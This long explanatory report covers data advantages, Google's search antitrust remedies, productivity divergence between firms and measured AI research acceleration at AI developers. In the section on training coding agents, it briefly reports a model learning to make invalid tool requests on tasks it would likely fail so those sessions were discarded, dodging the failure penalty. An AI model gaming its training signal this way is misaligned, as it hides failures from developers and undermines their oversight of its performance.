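Data also goes out of date. Suppose the drift adds 0.5 to the forecast error each period. Before collecting new data, a firm with Ω of 100 starts the next period with an error of 0.51, and a firm with Ω of 10 starts with 0.60. The first firm has ten times the knowledge, but its error is only 15% lower.

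Increasing returns can still outweigh diminishing returns early on. A firm with little data makes poor products, sells few of them and so learns slowly. As its data grows, it sells more and learns faster, until diminishing returns set in and growth levels off. A new firm may have to lose money at first, or give its product away, because it gets data from sales. Farboodi and Veldkamp compare this to Amazon, which lost $2.8 billion in its first 17 quarters as a public company.

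The model therefore predicts that a follower will struggle at first but that the leader won't keep pulling away. This prediction has two limitations. The model assumes that every firm is too small to affect prices, so a leader can't drive the others out. Also, growth levels off only when firms use data to run their existing business better. If they use data for research, growth can continue, and an AI developer that trains its next AI system on users' sessions is closer to that case.

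### When learning from customers protects a firm

The economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright distinguish between learning across users and learning within users. A spam filter learns across users, because one person's reports improve it for everyone, including new users. A music service learns within users when it works out what one listener likes. Learning across users helps a firm win new customers, while learning within users mostly helps it keep existing ones, because a rival service would have to learn their preferences from scratch.

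In *When Data Creates Competitive Advantage* (2020), Hagiu and Wright list other factors that affect whether data gives a company an advantage: how much the data adds to the product's value, how soon additional data stops helping, how quickly the data goes out of date, and whether rivals can buy similar data or copy the improvement. Data from smart thermostats gives their maker little advantage, because a thermostat learns a household's habits in a few days and a rival's can do the same.

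### Amazon's forecasts

In *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance*, Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2019) tested whether Amazon's retail sales forecasts improved with data on more products or with a longer sales history for each one. In theory, one source of forecast error shrinks with the square root of the number of products, and another with the square root of the length of the history. Quadrupling the number of products or the length of the history would therefore halve the corresponding error.

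In practice, a longer history improved the forecasts, but more products made almost no difference, so Amazon's wide range of products gave it little advantage in predicting sales of any one item. A long history is harder to get quickly, but the advantage it gives over a rival shrinks as both collect more data. By the square-root rule, a firm with four years of history has half the history-dependent error of a firm with one year. Ten years later, when the firms have 14 and 11 years of history, the first firm's error is only 11% lower. The data came from inside Amazon, where Bajari was chief economist, and retail forecasting may not resemble other uses of data.

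### How much search quality depends on users

Studies of search engines also find positive but modest returns. He et al. (2017) found that when the number of past searches for a phrase rose from 300 to 1,900, the share of people who clicked the top result rose by about two percentage points. Schaefer and Sapi (2023) found a gain of three to five points between the first search and the 5,000th. Lesley Chiou and Catherine Tucker found little sign that results got worse when search engines began deleting users' histories sooner.

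For a year, Allcott and colleagues followed 43,991 search terms that were new to Microsoft's Bing. People who search for a news event on the first day may click more than people who search a week later, so they counted only changes in clicks that came from a change in the top result. Each doubling of past searches raised the click rate by about half a percentage point. With all of Google's data, Bing's click rate would rise from 23.5% to 24.8%.

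The same study ran an experiment on whether users respond to quality. It recruited 2,354 Americans who searched on desktop computers, 96% of whom mainly used Google, and tracked their searches through a browser extension.

| What Google users were offered | What happened |
|---|---|
| A free choice of default search engine | 1.2% chose Bing |
| $10 to use Bing for two weeks, then a free choice | 58% accepted, and 33% of those stayed with Bing |
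| $10 to make Bing the default for two days, with no later prompt | 81% accepted, and Bing still had 46% of this group's searches after two months |

Many people therefore liked Bing more than they expected once they had tried it. Others never got around to switching back. Among those in the last group who kept using Bing, 42% said they had forgotten to change it or were too lazy.

The extension reversed the order of Bing's ordinary results for some of the people paid to use Bing. They noticed that the results were worse, but the share who stayed with Bing seems to have been only 3.4 percentage points lower than among the others. That difference could be due to chance, though the true effect could also be as large as nine points.

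Allcott and colleagues combined these estimates to simulate the whole feedback loop between users and data. When users moved from one search engine to the other for any reason, the resulting change in data increased the shift by only about 1%. Giving Bing all of Google's click data left Google's simulated share of the US desktop market at 88.9%. Making Bing the default for two weeks and then asking people to choose reduced Google's share by 15 percentage points.

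The simulation is more speculative than the experiment. It covers click data but not other advantages of size, such as a larger index of web pages, and it extrapolates from new search terms to common ones. More than 38% of Bing's searches are for phrases that people enter fewer than 100 times a year, and more data might matter most for those. Microsoft supplied the search data, and one of the economists has consulted for Google on litigation. Even so, the returns to data would have to be many times larger for this loop to compound.

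Google's lead has also lasted because it pays about $26 billion a year to be the default search engine on browsers and phones. Those defaults bring searches, the searches bring advertising revenue, and the revenue pays for the next round of defaults. This cycle would work even if Google learned nothing from click data.

### What the court ordered Google to share

A US federal judge, Amit Mehta, ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, partly through exclusive deals for default placement. He took a stronger view of data than the experiment supports, calling it "the essential raw material" of a search engine. In his remedies decision, Mehta (2025), in *United States v. Google LLC*, ordered Google to give approved competitors:

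- a one-time copy of certain records from its web index, such as page addresses, when it last visited each page and spam scores
- the data on searches and clicks behind two of its ranking systems, at least twice
- search results and ads that they can show while they build their own systems.

Google doesn't have to hand over its algorithms, its advertising data or the content of the pages it has indexed. It also kept its Chrome browser and can still pay for default placement, though not for exclusivity.

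Critics doubt that this is enough. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, says Google's index is at least ten times the size of its nearest rival's and worries that the narrower order will be ineffective. Sharma (2026) is more hopeful in *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work*, but notes that competitors can use Google's results for at most 40% of their searches in the first year, and for a smaller share later. A competitor of Google helped fund the research behind that article.

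In May 2026, Mehta refused to suspend the order during Google's appeal because the sharing was still months away. Google must get 45 days' notice before any competitor receives access, so it can request a suspension again (MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit*, 2026). Google wants the appeals court to overturn the monopoly finding itself. Federal and state enforcers have also appealed, and the states want a ban on payments for default placement, which they describe as buying "tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). Both sides have asked for a hearing as early as 9 December (Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

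### Training coding agents on live use

Coding agents produce richer data than search engines. A click suggests that a result looked useful, but when a developer keeps an agent's code for a month, that is evidence that the code worked.

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, trains its Tab model on live use. Tab suggests a programmer's next edit, and Cursor rewards the model when the programmer accepts a suggestion and penalises it when the programmer doesn't. In September 2025 the company said Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day, and that releasing a version and collecting data from it took about two hours. It reported that one version trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions, and that programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), but were interrupted less often.

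In March 2026 Cursor described a similar method for Composer, its model for longer tasks, with a new version as often as every five hours. In a comparison on live users, the share of edits that stayed in the code rose by about 2%, complaints in follow-up messages fell by about 3%, and delays fell by about 10%. Small gains could add up with updates this frequent, but only up to a limit. If programmers already keep 80% of an agent's edits, 11 more gains of 2% would bring that close to 100%.

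Training on live data can also reinforce unwanted behavior. Cursor at first discarded sessions in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided the penalty for failing. Cursor fixed this by counting those requests as failures.

More autonomy may weaken this loop, because if people don't judge each step, the developer can't easily tell which step caused a bad result. Automatic tests can partly replace those judgments, but a developer doesn't need many users to run them. When a firm buys its agent from a developer, the developer's other customers, including the firm's rivals, also get any improvement.

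### Privacy limits and substitutes for user data

Developers can't use much of the most valuable data. Since August 2025 Anthropic has asked individual users of Claude whether it can train on their chats and coding sessions, and it keeps the data for up to five years if they agree. The policy excludes business customers, and OpenAI doesn't train on business customers' data by default either. Developers therefore mostly can't train on large companies' private code, where agents do some of their hardest work, unless a customer agrees to share it. Sharing data under a court order also raises privacy problems. Google told Judge Mehta that people "have an interest in what happens to their search queries" (MediaPost's *Google Presses Judge To Lift Data-Sharing Mandate*).

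A developer with few users can instead train on synthetic tasks, made for example by inserting bugs into working software and asking a model to fix them. The SWE-smith project (2025) made about 50,000 such tasks from 128 public code projects, without customer data, and used them to train an open-weight model that solved 40% of the problems on a standard coding test.

Developers can also pay experts. Mercor, which supplies them, said in October 2025 that its contractors earned more than $85 an hour on average. At that rate, having experts spend three hours on each of 10,000 difficult tasks would cost about $2.6 million, a small sum for a leading AI company. A follower can sometimes also rent a service built on a leader's data. Sen (2024) describes a small search company that used the market leader's autocomplete service to produce its own suggestions.

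Abbott (2026) argues in *AI, Antitrust, and the Mirage of Data Dominance* that these substitutes make user data valuable but not essential. The Google case supports this argument for chatbots. Mehta found no evidence that Google's user data had made its AI products better than competitors', and Google had decided that training its base Gemini models on search data wasn't worth the cost. But that evidence dates from 2025 and mostly concerns answering questions. Synthetic tasks may leave out the unclear instructions and badly documented systems that agents encounter in real companies, so data from live sessions could matter more for agents than click data did for chatbots.

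### How early luck can decide a market

Network effects can lock in a leader even if its product never improves. The economist Brian Arthur set out the standard model in his 1989 paper *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*.

Suppose two agent platforms, A and B, start with no customers. Customers arrive one at a time in random order. Half would pay $9 a month more for A, and half would pay $9 a month more for B. A platform is also worth an extra $2 a month to each new customer for every customer it already has, because more customers bring more add-ons and advice. At first, everyone chooses the platform they prefer. Once A is five customers ahead, its larger network is worth $10 a month more than B's, so every later customer chooses A, including those who prefer B.

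Each platform starts with a 50% chance of winning. If the first three customers prefer A, which happens one time in eight, A's chance rises to 80%. On average, the market tips after 25 customers.

The winner can also be the worse product. In one of Arthur's examples, technology A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 1 for every ten people who adopt it. Technology B starts at 4 but gains 3 for every ten. After 30 adoptions B would be better for everyone, but each newcomer compares the values at the time they choose, so they all choose A.

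Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis object that somebody usually has a reason to prevent this mistake. Nobody owns the technologies in Arthur's model. If a company owned B and A was five ahead, the company could keep B's natural customers by offering them a discount of just over $1 a month. A company that expected its product to be much better in the long run could pay early customers to adopt it and recover the money later. Large customers can also agree among themselves to switch.

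They also dispute the famous examples. *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) argues that the evidence for the Dvorak keyboard over the usual QWERTY layout was weak, and that August Dvorak was involved in some of it. A US government test in 1956 found no advantage in retraining typists. Betamax video recorders came before VHS, but VHS won, and its tapes could record for longer, which many buyers wanted.

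The search experiment partly supports both sides. Paying Google users $1 to use Bing for two weeks raised Bing's share among them to 31%, so a challenger can buy trials cheaply. But Microsoft has had years and plenty of money to do this, and Google's share remains near 90%. The objection is also weaker against a leader that can match every discount.

### Connectors, shared protocols and stored memory

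An agent is more useful if connectors let it reach a firm's email, files and databases. If each agent needed its own connector for each tool, five agents and 1,000 tools would require 5,000 connectors. Tool makers would build for the most popular agent first, and Arthur's model would apply closely.

In November 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI agents to tools. Each tool and each agent needs to support it only once, so connecting 1,000 tools to five agents takes 1,005 pieces of software instead of 5,000. OpenAI adopted the protocol in March 2025, and Google announced support in April. By December 2025, when Anthropic transferred it to a foundation that its competitors also support, the protocol had more than 10,000 active public servers, the programs that connect tools to agents. A new connector now adds value to every compatible agent,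 so the network effect strengthens the protocol much more than any one company's product.

But a shared protocol doesn't require anyone to grant access. In 2025 Salesforce changed the terms of its workplace chat service, Slack, to stop other companies from copying messages in bulk into their own AI search products. A company that owns both an agent and the tools people work in can give its own agent better access to those tools, whatever standard other agents use.

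Stored memory is a different source of lock-in. When an agent remembers a customer's preferences and past projects, it is doing what Hagiu and Wright call within-user learning. The customer loses that knowledge by leaving, though some of it is easy to move. Anthropic suggests that new users ask their old chatbot to list what it remembers and paste the answer into Claude. Many coding agents read instructions from a plain text file called AGENTS.md, which stays with the customer's code after a switch.

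A firm's knowledge of how far to trust an agent is harder to transfer to a new one. The firm might check an agent's work for six months before letting it run unattended, and learn which jobs it handles badly. If the firm switches agents, it has to repeat much of that checking, and temporarily gives up part of its autonomy premium. Suppose it pays $100,000 a year for an agent and a rival charges 10% less. If new connections, tests and extra supervision cost $15,000, switching takes 18 months to pay off. If open standards reduce the cost to $5,000, it takes six. Most of that $5,000 would probably go on supervision, which a shared protocol does little to reduce.

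## Productivity gaps between leading and lagging firms after digital adoption

Besides learning how far to trust an agent, a firm has to reorganise its work around the agent, as firms had to with earlier digital tools. By 2000 almost any company in a rich country could buy computers, business software and an internet connection, yet over the next decade the most productive firms moved further ahead of the rest.

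### How far the leading firms moved ahead

In each industry and year, *The Best versus the Rest* (Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal, 2019) compares the most productive 5% of firms worldwide, which it calls the frontier, with all the others. It uses company accounts for 1997 to 2014 from 24 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and leaves out farming, finance and firms with 20 or fewer employees. The frontier has about 80 firms in a typical industry, and they produce three to four times as much per worker as the others.

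| Output per worker, 2001–2013 | Growth at frontier firms | Growth at other firms | Rise in the ratio between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 2.8% a year | 0.6% a year | 30% |
| Services | 3.6% a year | 0.4% a year | 47% |

The divergence was greatest in information technology services, where the top 2% of firms also pulled away from the rest of the top 5% by 3.4% a year.

The firms at the frontier kept changing, so these figures don't necessarily show individual firms compounding their advantages. In services, only 48% of frontier firms in the early 2000s had been there a year earlier. A decade later the share was 55%, so leading firms had become harder to displace, but almost half of them were still new each year. Some of this turnover comes from firms having one good year, but the gap also widened when Andrews and colleagues averaged each firm's productivity over three years.

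They also measured how quickly firms catch up. A firm far behind the frontier usually grows faster than one close to it, because it has more to copy. This effect weakened by almost 30% between the late 1990s and 2010–14. In the earlier equation for the lead, this means a lower erosion rate, which can widen a gap without any compounding. In the earlier example where the lead levelled off at 22%, cutting net erosion by 30% would raise that limit to 33%. Thirteen years of data can't show whether the real gap was heading for a limit like this.

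### Superstar firms

In the United States, the leading firms also took a larger share of sales. *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) uses the five-yearly Economic Census to study 676 industries between 1982 and 2012. In the paper, "superstar firms" are the few highly productive firms that take most of an industry's sales. The average share of sales going to an industry's four largest firms rose in all six sectors studied. It rose fastest in retail, by about 2.3 percentage points every five years, or 14 points over the whole period, compared with 1.0 point every five years in manufacturing and 0.75 in services.

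Industries that became more concentrated also tended to have faster growth in productivity and innovation. This is easier to explain if better firms are winning customers than if monopolies have stopped trying. Concentration also rose in Europe, where regulators have been tougher on large firms, so weak American competition policy is probably not the main cause.

Even when concentration rises, "one dominant firm could swiftly replace another", as Autor and colleagues point out, so Bessen, Denk and colleagues measured how often industry leaders lost their position. The rate rose for several decades after 1970 but has fallen sharply since 2000. Bessen (2023) puts a leading bank's chance of being displaced within four years at 14.9% in the 1990s and 10.1% in the 2010s. If those rates stayed constant, a leading bank could expect to keep its position for about 25 years at the 1990s rate and 38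 years at the 2010s rate.

Leadership in one industry rarely spread to others. The largest firm in an industry operated in an average of 13 other industries in 1982, but fewer than nine by 2012. Amazon, which has expanded into many markets, is an exception.

### Software as a fixed cost

Suppose two retailers can buy an ordering system that costs $10 million a year and cuts the cost of handling an order from $10 to $9. The retailer with 50 million orders a year saves $40 million after paying for the system, or 80 cents an order. The one with five million orders would lose $5 million a year, so it doesn't buy the system.

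If lower prices then bring the large retailer another ten million orders, its net saving rises from 80 to 83 cents an order. That saving can't exceed $1 an order, however much the retailer grows. Spreading a fixed cost over more sales therefore gives a leader increasing returns, but these soon weaken unless it keeps finding new systems worth buying.

De Ridder (2019), in *Market Power and Innovation in the Intangible Economy*, argues that spending on software explains much of the change in productivity. Software's share of US corporate investment grew from 3% in 1980 to 18% in recent years. He estimates that fixed costs rose from 13% to 23% of total costs at listed American firms between 1979 and 2015, and from 9% to 14% at French firms between 1994 and 2016.

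In De Ridder's model, firms that use software well can keep out rivals with better products. Suppose an established firm's unit cost is $8, and a newcomer with a unit cost of $10 offers a product worth $1 more to customers. The established firm can charge just under $9 and keep every customer. Newcomers expect this, so they invest less in research. In his simulation of the United States, the spread of software speeds up productivity growth for about eight years, then leaves annual growth 0.3 percentage points lower than before.

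In *Information Technology and Returns to Scale*, Lashkari, Bauer and Boussard (2019) found that larger French firms use information technology more intensively than smaller ones in the same industry. They suggest that the technology helps managers run an organisation that would otherwise be too big to coordinate.

### Systems that rivals can't buy

Many leading firms write their own software, at a total cost of about $250 billion a year in the United States. Bessen (2020) estimates in *Industry Concentration and Information Technology* that this proprietary technology accounts for most of the rise in concentration, and that the top four firms in each industry benefit disproportionately. Walmart, for example, has its own system for tracking stock and deliveries. A smaller chain can't buy that system and has too few stores to justify building its own.

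Software agents could weaken both barriers by making custom software cheaper to write. If the ordering system cost $1 million a year instead of $10 million, it would pay for itself at one million orders instead of ten million, and the smaller retailer would buy it. Firms have already started to build more of their own software. In a mid-2026 McKinsey survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build the same thing with coding agents.

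### Whether knowledge spreads more slowly

A different explanation is that laggards find it harder to learn from leaders. In *What Happened to U.S. Business Dynamism?*, Akcigit and Ates (2019) model two firms in each industry competing to have the better technology. If copying gets harder, the leader moves further ahead, and the follower cuts back on research because it has less hope of overtaking. The leader then faces less of a threat and also experiments less, so the gap widens even though both firms slow down.

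Akcigit and Ates fitted the model to the US economy of 1980 and tested four possible causes of ten later trends, including higher concentration, wider productivity gaps and fewer new firms. The candidates were lower corporate taxes, larger research subsidies, higher entry costs and slower spread of knowledge. Slower spread of knowledge explained more than 70% of most of the trends and at least half of each. The other three rarely explained more than 10%.

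Those percentages depend on which causes were compared. The rising fixed cost of software wasn't one of the four, so the result doesn't count against De Ridder. Direct evidence on the spread of knowledge is also mixed. Akcigit and Ates show that patents have become more concentrated among the firms that already own the most. But Braguinsky, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Mega Firms and New Technological Trajectories in the U.S.*, found that after 2001 knowledge spread more from the novel patents of the very largest firms, relative to those of other firms. Both findings could be true, because firms rarely patent the software they use to run their business.

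In a report, the Economic Innovation Group, an American policy organisation, also blamed slower diffusion for the decline in business dynamism. ITIF's *No, Market Leaders Are Not Driving Declines in Innovation and Economic Dynamism* (2024) criticises the report's assumptions and argues that a wider productivity gap can be beneficial. This argument has some merit when the gap widens because leaders improve. But in the OECD data, industries with more divergence had slower productivity growth overall, which suggests that laggards' weakness accounted for much of the gap.

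### Prices, measurement and regulation

Company accounts record revenue, not physical output, so a firm that raises its prices can look more productive. Andrews and colleagues corrected for this by estimating each firm's markup, the ratio of its price to the cost of producing one more unit. Rising markups explained less than a third of the divergence, and only in services. Most of the change in markups also reversed after the 2008 financial crisis, while the productivity gap remained.

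Productivity gaps are hard to interpret because accounts leave out many of the investments that make a firm productive, such as training, brand-building and better ways of organising work. If leading firms spend more on these, part of their measured productivity advantage is a return on this uncounted spending.

Countries opened their markets at different speeds, which offers another way to test the explanations. In service industries across 14 countries, the gap grew less where governments removed more barriers to competition. Andrews and colleagues estimate that about 40% of the divergence in these industries would have disappeared if reform everywhere had been as fast as in telecommunications. In law and accounting, for example, the gap would have grown by 2.1% a year instead of 3.8%. If regulation has an effect that large, technology can't be the whole explanation.

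A combination of causes best fits the evidence. Fixed costs and proprietary systems explain why the gap is widest in software-heavy services and why large firms gain most. Barriers to competition explain why the gap differs between countries with access to the same technology. Markups explain a smaller part of the gap.

### Paying first and gaining later

Absorptive capacity matters because firms rarely benefit from a new technology until they have changed how they work. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) calls the resulting pattern a J-curve because measured productivity falls before it rises. A firm first spends money on new processes and training, which its accounts record as costs rather than assets. When these investments later raise output, measured productivity rises because the accounts include the extra output but not the assets that helped produce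 it.

Suppose a firm with 100 staff produces 100 units a year. For two years, ten of the staff redesign its processes and train the others to use a new tool, so output falls to 90. From the third year, output is 115. An identical rival makes the same change two years later. The early adopter produces 10% less than its rival for two years, then 28% more for two years, and then the same amount. Anyone who compared the firms only in the third or fourth year could greatly overestimate how long the lead would last.

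The dip can protect an early adopter, because a rival has to go through it too. If the rival can't afford two bad years, or has nobody who knows how to run the project, the early adopter keeps its 15% advantage. But the dip also delays the early adopter's gains, and the firm may give up before they arrive.

Counting hidden investment in computer hardware and software would put the level of US productivity 15.9% above the official figure by the end of 2017. In 2018, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the equivalent effect for AI was still small but growing.

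Studies of ownership give more direct evidence that organisations differ in how much they gain from the same tools. De Ridder cites work by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen, which found that European workplaces with American owners gained more productivity from information technology, and that workplaces began to gain more after an American firm bought them. The country and its access to computers stayed the same, which suggests that management explains the difference. Another study he cites found that poor management explains both why Italian firms adopted little information technology and why the firms that adopted it gained less.

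### What firms have gained from AI

In *Artificial Intelligence, Firm Growth, and Product Innovation* (2024), Tania Babina, Anastassia Fedyk and colleagues measured AI investment by listed American firms from 2010 to 2018, using résumés and job advertisements to count employees with AI skills. When a firm's AI investment rose by one standard deviation more than others', its sales grew about 20% more over the eight years, or a little over 2% a year. Firms that were already large gained most. Employment also grew about 18% more, so sales per worker hardly changed. AI seems to have helped these firms develop new products and expand, without making each worker much more productive.

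In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), Kristina McElheran, Mu-Jeung Yang and colleagues used census data on American manufacturers and found that productivity fell after firms adopted AI, especially at older firms, but that adopters tended to do better than non-adopters over a longer period. This pattern is called a J-curve. In *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (2026), Iñaki Aldasoro, Leonardo Gambacorta and colleagues estimated that AI raised output per worker by about 4% at European firms. The gains went mainly to medium-sized and large firms, and were larger at firms that also invested in training, software and data. A 4% gain is a one-time increase unless something makes it grow, and neither study shows that it grows.

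OpenAI's customer data suggest a much faster divergence. *Enterprise signals* defines "frontier" firms as the 10% of business customers whose AI models produce the most tokens (short pieces of text) per active user in a given month. In January 2026 they used 2.6 times as many tokens per user as typical firms (the middle 10%), and by June they used 8.3 times as many. The ratio was highest in information and technology, at 11.7, and lowest in manufacturing, at 5.3. Both groups could use the same models, but frontier firms were more likely to connect them to company data and tools. About 19% of their active users used skills, which are reusable sets of instructions, each week, compared with 3% at typical firms.

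These numbers measure how much firms use AI, not what they gain from it, as OpenAI acknowledges. Agents produce far more text than chatbots. If an employee gets 10,000 tokens a day from a chatbot, adding one agent job of 73,000 tokens would raise that day's total 8.3-fold, whether the job saved an hour or produced nothing useful. OpenAI also reselects its frontier firms each month by the same measure it uses to compare them, so the widening ratio doesn't show that any particular firm is pulling away. OpenAI sells the product, so it benefits if customers worry about falling behind.

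Heavy users of AI probably differed from other firms before they adopted it. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) reports that, among listed American companies, business customers had more assets, employees and research spending than companies that hadn't adopted OpenAI's enterprise product. If these customers later outperform other companies, some of the difference would have appeared without AI.

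### Many users, few higher profits

McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,719 responses in May and June. Nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one part of the business, and 80% of those who used it themselves said it had made them more productive. But only 37% said AI had added anything to their organisation's profit, about the same share as a year earlier.

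Among organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion, the share using AI agents beyond the trial stage rose from 27% to 40% in a year, while it stayed at 22% among smaller ones. The fixed-cost explanation predicts this pattern, since connecting agents to company systems costs a small firm more per employee.

Only 6% of respondents said that AI contributed at least 5% of profit and had brought significant value. Nearly three quarters of this group had fundamentally redesigned the way they work around AI, compared with a quarter of the others. This group was also more likely to have decided when a person must check an AI system's output. So the firms that report the largest gains tend to decide carefully where AI needs supervision rather than simply supervising it less.

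The survey can't prove that redesigning work caused the higher profits. The group contains only 92 respondents, who judged their own results, and a profitable company can more easily afford a reorganisation. McKinsey also sells advice on reorganising. A flat share of firms with higher profits doesn't rule out productivity gains either, because competition can force firms to pass those gains on to customers, and AI suppliers may take part of them.

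### When AI helps the least skilled most

Experiments on individual workers often find that AI narrows gaps. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents in *Generative AI at Work* (2025). An AI assistant that suggested replies raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 15% on average. Less skilled and less experienced workers gained about 30%, while the best workers gained little and the quality of their work fell slightly. The assistant had learned from past conversations which replies worked, so its suggestions spread the best workers' methods to the others.

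A tool that helps novices more than experts could also narrow gaps between firms. Suppose a leading firm's experienced staff solve three problems an hour and a lagging firm's novices solve two. If the tool raises the novices' output by 30% and leaves the experts' unchanged, the leading firm's advantage falls from 50% to 15%. A tool trained on the leading firm's conversations would also transfer some of that firm's knowledge to the lagging firm if the supplier sold it to both.

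How AI affects the gap between strong and weak performers depends on the task. Support staff answer similar questions many times, and an AI assistant suggests what to write, whereas people running a business have to decide which advice to take. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Nicholas Otis and colleagues, studied small-business owners in Kenya who were given an AI adviser. Owners who had been doing well improved their results by about 15%, while those who had been doing badly did about 8% worse. Choosing work for an autonomous agent, and noticing when it has gone wrong, is closer to running a business than to answering support questions.

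### Access or ability

Most of the productivity gap between firms that can buy the same technology comes from their ability to use it. The clearest evidence is the workplaces that improved under new owners. The McKinsey survey also supports this, since nearly all the firms in it have AI but few have profited from it. Access matters more when a leading firm builds its own systems or when a product is too expensive for a small firm. It matters less for AI agents, which suppliers sell by the month, than it did for Walmart's logistics.

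If the cautious software firm from the beginning copies its rival's looser rule, it can stop requiring approvals in a day, but it may need a year or two to write the tests, set the permissions and train the people that make unsupervised work worthwhile. The rival's lead would last about that long, unless the rival kept reorganising faster than the cautious firm could follow. The decade of divergence in the OECD data suggests that some firms manage this, though many frontier firms lose their place at the frontier within a year.

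## AI companies' own use of research agents: the measured speed-up

Firms that buy AI agents mostly choose from the same products, but the companies that develop those agents also have newer models that nobody outside can use yet, and they use them to build the next ones. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI published figures on how its researchers use agents, and Anthropic let outsiders estimate how much faster its research had become. The reported speed-ups range from about 1.1-fold to 12-fold, mostly because people measured different things.

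### Using a model before anyone else can

A developer's staff can use a new model as soon as it works well enough to be useful. Customers have to wait while the company tests the model's safety, makes it cheap enough to serve and decides whether to sell it. Mink argues in *OpenAI’s research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage* that early access and large budgets for running agents could together give AI companies a compounding lead in research.

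Early access alone gives a developer a limited lead if it keeps releasing its models. Suppose it finishes a new model every six months, each model makes researchers 20% more productive than the last, and staff get it three months before customers do. Staff are then 20% more productive than outside researchers for half of each year and equally productive for the other half, so their average lead stays at 10%. If the developer stopped releasing its models, the lead would be 20% after the first model it withheld, 44% after the second and 73% after the third. Rivals with strong unreleased models would fall behind by much less.

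Developers can also afford to use far more AI than most of their customers. In October 2026 the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day at customer prices, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), and Udinmwen puts the heaviest use at up to $23,000 a day. Over 250 working days, $2,400 a day comes to $600,000 a year. OpenAI probably pays less because it only covers the cost of running the models, though it could have used the same chips to serve customers.

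### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most thorough outside estimate is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Several METR researchers, equivalent to about 2.5 full-time staff, were at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try them.

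METR measured progress using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast they have risen since.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8) |
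| Other ways of analysing the same benchmarks | 1.1–2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the wider range comes from changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. METR gave two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

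Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who saw only the public models could argue that Anthropic made one large jump with its Mythos Preview model (a level effect) and otherwise kept to its old pace. Adding the recent unreleased models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9 and makes a lasting change in the growth rate more likely, although a year of data can't rule out a jump followed by a slowdown.

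METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the pace has doubled, other causes alone would have raised it to 1.2 times the old rate, and AI then raised it by another 67%. If the pace is actually 1.3 times the old rate and AI's share is the same, AI raised it by only about 23% beyond the effect of other causes. METR called its guess substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share.

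METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. METR had access to internal compute records, so its conclusion is more convincing than the speculation in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* that Mythos Preview may have jumped ahead because Anthropic trained it with unusually large amounts of compute. Hiring is a stronger alternative explanation, and one Anthropic researcher told METR it was probably the biggest factor.

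These figures compare Anthropic with its own past, so they don't show that it gained on any other company. If OpenAI's research also became twice as fast, neither company would have increased its lead over the other, measured in time, though both would have moved further ahead of developers without such agents.

### The evidence Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the removed material. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, publicly gave a similar reason and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder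 to check.

If Anthropic is right, knowing how to use research agents well is a valuable secret that rivals could copy, and keeping it private helps Anthropic hold its lead for longer. That secrecy also prevents outsiders from testing the claim. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but readers can't examine the analysis behind that conclusion.

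METR disclosed several facts that bear on its independence. One team member received a job offer from Anthropic during the period and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety before METR reached a conclusion. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

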